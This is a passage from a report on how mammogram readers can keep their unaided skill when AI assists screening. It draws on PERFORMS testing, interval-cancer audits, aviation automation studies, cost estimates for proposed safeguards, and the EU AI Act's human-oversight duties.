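All of these experiments measured performance within one or a few sessions, so none can show whether a display preserves skill over years. By Bainbridge's reasoning, readers who search first or ask about particular spots should keep their search skills better than readers who see marks from the start, because they still have to search the whole image. Showing marks only on request might do less to preserve judgement, since readers can consult the computer about every doubtful spot before making up their own minds. To find out, researchers would have to assign readers to different displays for months or years and then test them without the computer.

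## Keeping skill through unaided practice, testing and audit

A service could leave the display unchanged and maintain readers' skill by giving them unaided practice, testing them, and tracking which cancers they and the AI miss. British breast screening already does part of this, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Volumes, test sets and missed cancers

The NHS programme expects each reader to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. This guarantees plenty of practice, but a reader who always has AI on the screen could meet the minimum for a whole career without making one unaided decision.

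Readers also take a yearly test called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), in which they read a standard set of mammograms with known outcomes. The programme has used it since 1991, and it is compulsory for every UK practitioner, according to Loughborough University, whose research underpins the test. In England, *Breast screening quality assurance standards in radiology* also comes with a form for appraising each reader once a year.

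When a cancer appears between screens, staff review the earlier images and classify what was visible. According to *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers*, the NHS guidance on these reviews, readers who study subtle early signs have become better at detecting small cancers.

A test is useful only if it predicts how people read in the clinic. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2020) compared readers' screening results with their PERFORMS scores and found some evidence that the test does this. About 14% of the women recalled in real screening by readers with unusually poor scores had cancer, compared with 17% for other readers. (The abstract prints these figures as 0.14% and 0.17%, but they must be proportions, because about a quarter of the women recalled in England have cancer.) The difference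 is statistically significant but small. It measures how often a recall was right, so it doesn't show that the poor scorers missed more cancers.

Dutch researchers were more doubtful about a similar test. *Experiences with a self-test for Dutch breast screening radiologists* (2014) describes how they invited 144 radiologists to read 60 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. They planned to make the test compulsory but not to set a pass mark, because they did not know how scores related to performance in screening. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Self-tested QA could become routine for Dutch breast imagers*, they wrote that a realistic set would need thousands of cases.

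Other countries may have less existing quality assurance to build on. Michalopoulou, Gilbert and Chen cite a 2023 survey that found it varied widely across Europe.

### Three misses a year

Routine work teaches a reader very little about the AI's missed cancers. Suppose that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the AI misses 10% of the cancers, and a reader examines 5,000 women a year:

5,000 × 0.006 × 0.10 = 3

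Over the same year, an AI that wrongly flagged 11% of healthy women would give the reader about 550 false alarms to dismiss.

Feedback on the three misses is also slow and incomplete. If the reader overlooks one too, three years may pass in England before anyone finds it. Even then, the reader will only learn that the AI missed it if somebody has kept the AI's output.

With so few cases, neither readers nor their managers could notice a decline. In the 2004 British experiment, the catch rate was 57% without CAD and 39% with it. A reader whose rate fell by that much would catch 1.2 of the three machine misses a year instead of 1.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a service would need about 117 machine misses before it and another 117 after it. One reader would take 39 years to encounter the first 117.

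A service with 20 readers could collect 117 decisions in about two years by pooling their results. But many of those decisions would concern the same women, and the service would have to wait for the interval cancers to appear before it could count them.

### Testing readers on the AI's mistakes

A test set gets around the shortage. Staff could run the local AI on stored mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer, and pick out the cancers it missed. Experts would remove any cancers that nobody could have seen. The rest would be mixed with mammograms of ordinary cancers and of healthy women, so that a low score from the AI did not reveal the answer.

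Each reader would read the set twice, once without AI and once with it, some weeks apart and in either order. The share of the AI's misses that the reader caught unaided would measure skill, and the drop in that share when the AI's output was visible would measure automation bias. If the unaided share fell from year to year, that would suggest deskilling. Never-skilling would show up as a lower unaided share among readers who trained with AI than among similar readers who trained without it.

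A set with 20 of the AI's misses would show a reader as many misses as nearly seven years of routine work. Evans and colleagues' radiologists read 100 cases in about three hours. At that pace, a 60-case set would take under two hours, or under four for both readings.

A test with 20 cancers is still too small to judge one reader. If a reader catches 57% of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. For the average of 20 readers, the margin of error on a change between two years is about seven points at best, which is small enough to detect an 18-point fall. The test is therefore better suited to checking a service than to deciding who may read images.

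If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses 10% of those cancers, an audit needs the records of about 33,000 women to find 20 that the AI missed. A small clinic would take years to collect that many records, but a national scheme could pool cases from every clinic that uses the same product.

New software will miss different cancers, so the test set has to change, and lower scores on a harder set would look like a loss of skill. Giving the same set in the same year to readers at sites without AI would solve this problem. PERFORMS already reaches every British reader, and its past results could show how they performed before AI arrived.

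However, readers try harder in a test, and the researchers on the Polish colonoscopy study suspected that AI had reduced effort rather than ability, so a test could miss the decline. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding known cases in a clinic's ordinary workload. A service could do the same with cancers its AI had missed, to measure how many of them readers catch under normal conditions. It would have to intercept the resulting recalls, and each hidden case would take time from real patients.

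### What pilots forget

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots and navigation computers do much of the flying while pilots watch. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, got much worse.

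Airline pilots leave much of their flying to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off, and none practised navigating without the computer.

| Task | Errors |
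|---|---|
| **Flying by hand on arrival** | |
| Strayed off course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments |
| **Navigating without the computer** | |
| Failed to set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| **Handling a faulty instrument, with warnings disabled** | |
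| Followed a faulty altimeter off the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Followed faulty airspeed readings until the stall warning | 15 of 16 pilots |

Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. The instrument failures come closest to what an overseer of AI has to handle, and the pilots evidently found them much easier to notice than to deal with. All 16 noticed the altimeter fault, but 12 strayed from their altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters in the cockpit and seven of the 11 who did.

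Werfelman (2015), in the Flight Safety Foundation article *Use It or Lose It*, says the study by Casner and colleagues shows that heavy use of automation causes pilots to lose cognitive skills. The study does not establish this, because it had no earlier measurements of these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation. Some of the tasks may just be hard. The 1971 study did measure a loss of skill, but that loss came from not flying at all.

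Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But pilots who daydream in the simulator may be less careful in general.

### Does the official advice to pilots work?

Under US rules, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone by sight, but the limit is six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought. These rules restrict pilots who have stopped flying, but not those who fly often and leave the work to a computer. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration therefore encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow.

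Casner and colleagues also recommend more practice, especially at navigating and diagnosing faults. They suggest using inexpensive computer simulators for this, or monitoring the automation more closely, though they doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails. They tested none of these remedies.

In the study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven handled the failures no better than the others. Seven people are too few to show that the training was useless. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for new ones. Mammogram readers could have the same problem if they saw the same AI mistakes in every test.

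### Proposals for radiology and their costs

No study has tested whether any of the following measures preserves mammogram readers' skill over months or years. The costs are rough estimates.

| Proposal | Evidence | Staff time | Effect on cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen a tenth of women without AI | Only proposed | 4,600 extra readings per 50,000 women screened | About 7 fewer found at screening |
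| Test readers yearly on the AI's misses | Tests of this kind exist, but nobody has tested whether they preserve skill | Under 4 hours per reader | None directly |
| Record disagreements with the AI | Only proposed | About 1.5 hours per reader per year | None directly |
| Audit the AI after each update | Only proposed | Little reading, but much work on records | None directly |
| Teach residents to read before seeing the AI's output | Tested in short experiments, not as training | Little | Could go either way |

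In MASAI, the Swedish trial, radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 in ordinary double reading. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Going back to double reading for 5,000 women would mean 4,600 more readings, or about 38 hours of work at half a minute each, and seven fewer cancers found. Based on the trial's interval cancers, only about one of those seven would appear before the next screen, though that estimate is uncertain.

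A service could avoid most of this harm by having readers record their decisions unaided, then running the AI on the same mammograms at the end of the session. But readers who know the AI will check their work might search less carefully. Practice on stored mammograms avoids both problems and can include far more cancers, though it takes time away from routine reading.

The Polish and Japanese endoscopists both alternated between working with and without AI, but only the Polish group's detection rate fell, so the colonoscopy results don't show whether part-time unaided work is enough to maintain skill.

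Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* proposes a nine-item curriculum that includes keeping a record of disagreements with the AI. Radiologists would write one line whenever they overruled the AI or it overruled them. After a year, Pesapane argues, the record would show where the AI fails in that department. Recording 550 false alarms at ten seconds each would take about an hour and a half.

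That should work well for false alarms but less well for missed cancers. One reader's record would contain at most about three missed cancers a year. If the reader and the AI both miss a cancer, they don't disagree, so the case isn't recorded at the time. The department would have to add these cases later from its reviews of interval cancers.

Hall reports that, to deal with software updates, Paola Clauser proposes that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms that represents its own patients. Detecting a rise in the AI's miss rate from 10% to 20% would take up to about 200 cancers, or the records of about 33,000 women. Testing on stored images also can't reveal a problem caused by a new X-ray machine. Staff could look for that problem by monitoring the share of women who get high AI scores, where a sudden change is visible within days.

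An audit makes patients less dependent on readers' skill, though it does not improve that skill. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the AI's results over many cases. A gradual decline is much easier to see in combined results than in individual cases.

Pesapane also wants residents to make their own reading before opening the AI's output, and says this takes the fewest resources of any protection against being swayed by it. In the short experiments described earlier, people who searched first missed fewer cancers overall but more of those the aid had marked correctly. Nobody has followed residents trained this way to see how well they read without AI.

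Pesapane points out that none of the nine items is about finding cancer, and argues that education should no longer aim to produce doctors who outperform machines at detection. But when the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, someone has to find the cancer in the images, which takes more than knowing that AI can be wrong. A curriculum for overseers therefore has to teach detection.

### What the EU AI Act requires

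The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

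The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither article requires anyone to measure overseers' skill or maintain it through practice. The Act sets no minimum skill level, no test and no equivalent of the pilots' six-month rule, though a regulator could argue that "necessary competence" has to last as long as the person does the job. A hospital could apparently comply by appointing experienced radiologists and training them on the product, even if it never checked how many of the AI's misses they caught.

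The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is a weak substitute. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes this duty as difficult to enforce and argues that focusing on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs. An overseer who understood it that way might watch for false alarms and forget that the more dangerous mistake in mammography is taking the absence of a mark to mean there is no cancer.

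The Act's rule on records also falls short. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. A hospital that deleted the logs after six months would lose the evidence needed to calculate a catch rate, because many interval cancers appear a year or more after the screen.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the deal behind this regulation left medical AI in the high-risk category.

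A model already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, and hospitals can keep buying new copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those used in publicly run screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The 2026 regulation also weakened a separate AI literacy duty, which already applies. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

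Articles 14 and 26 may not apply to mammography software. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. A progress report from the Council of the EU (2026) gives early 2027 as the target for Parliament's vote on its position.
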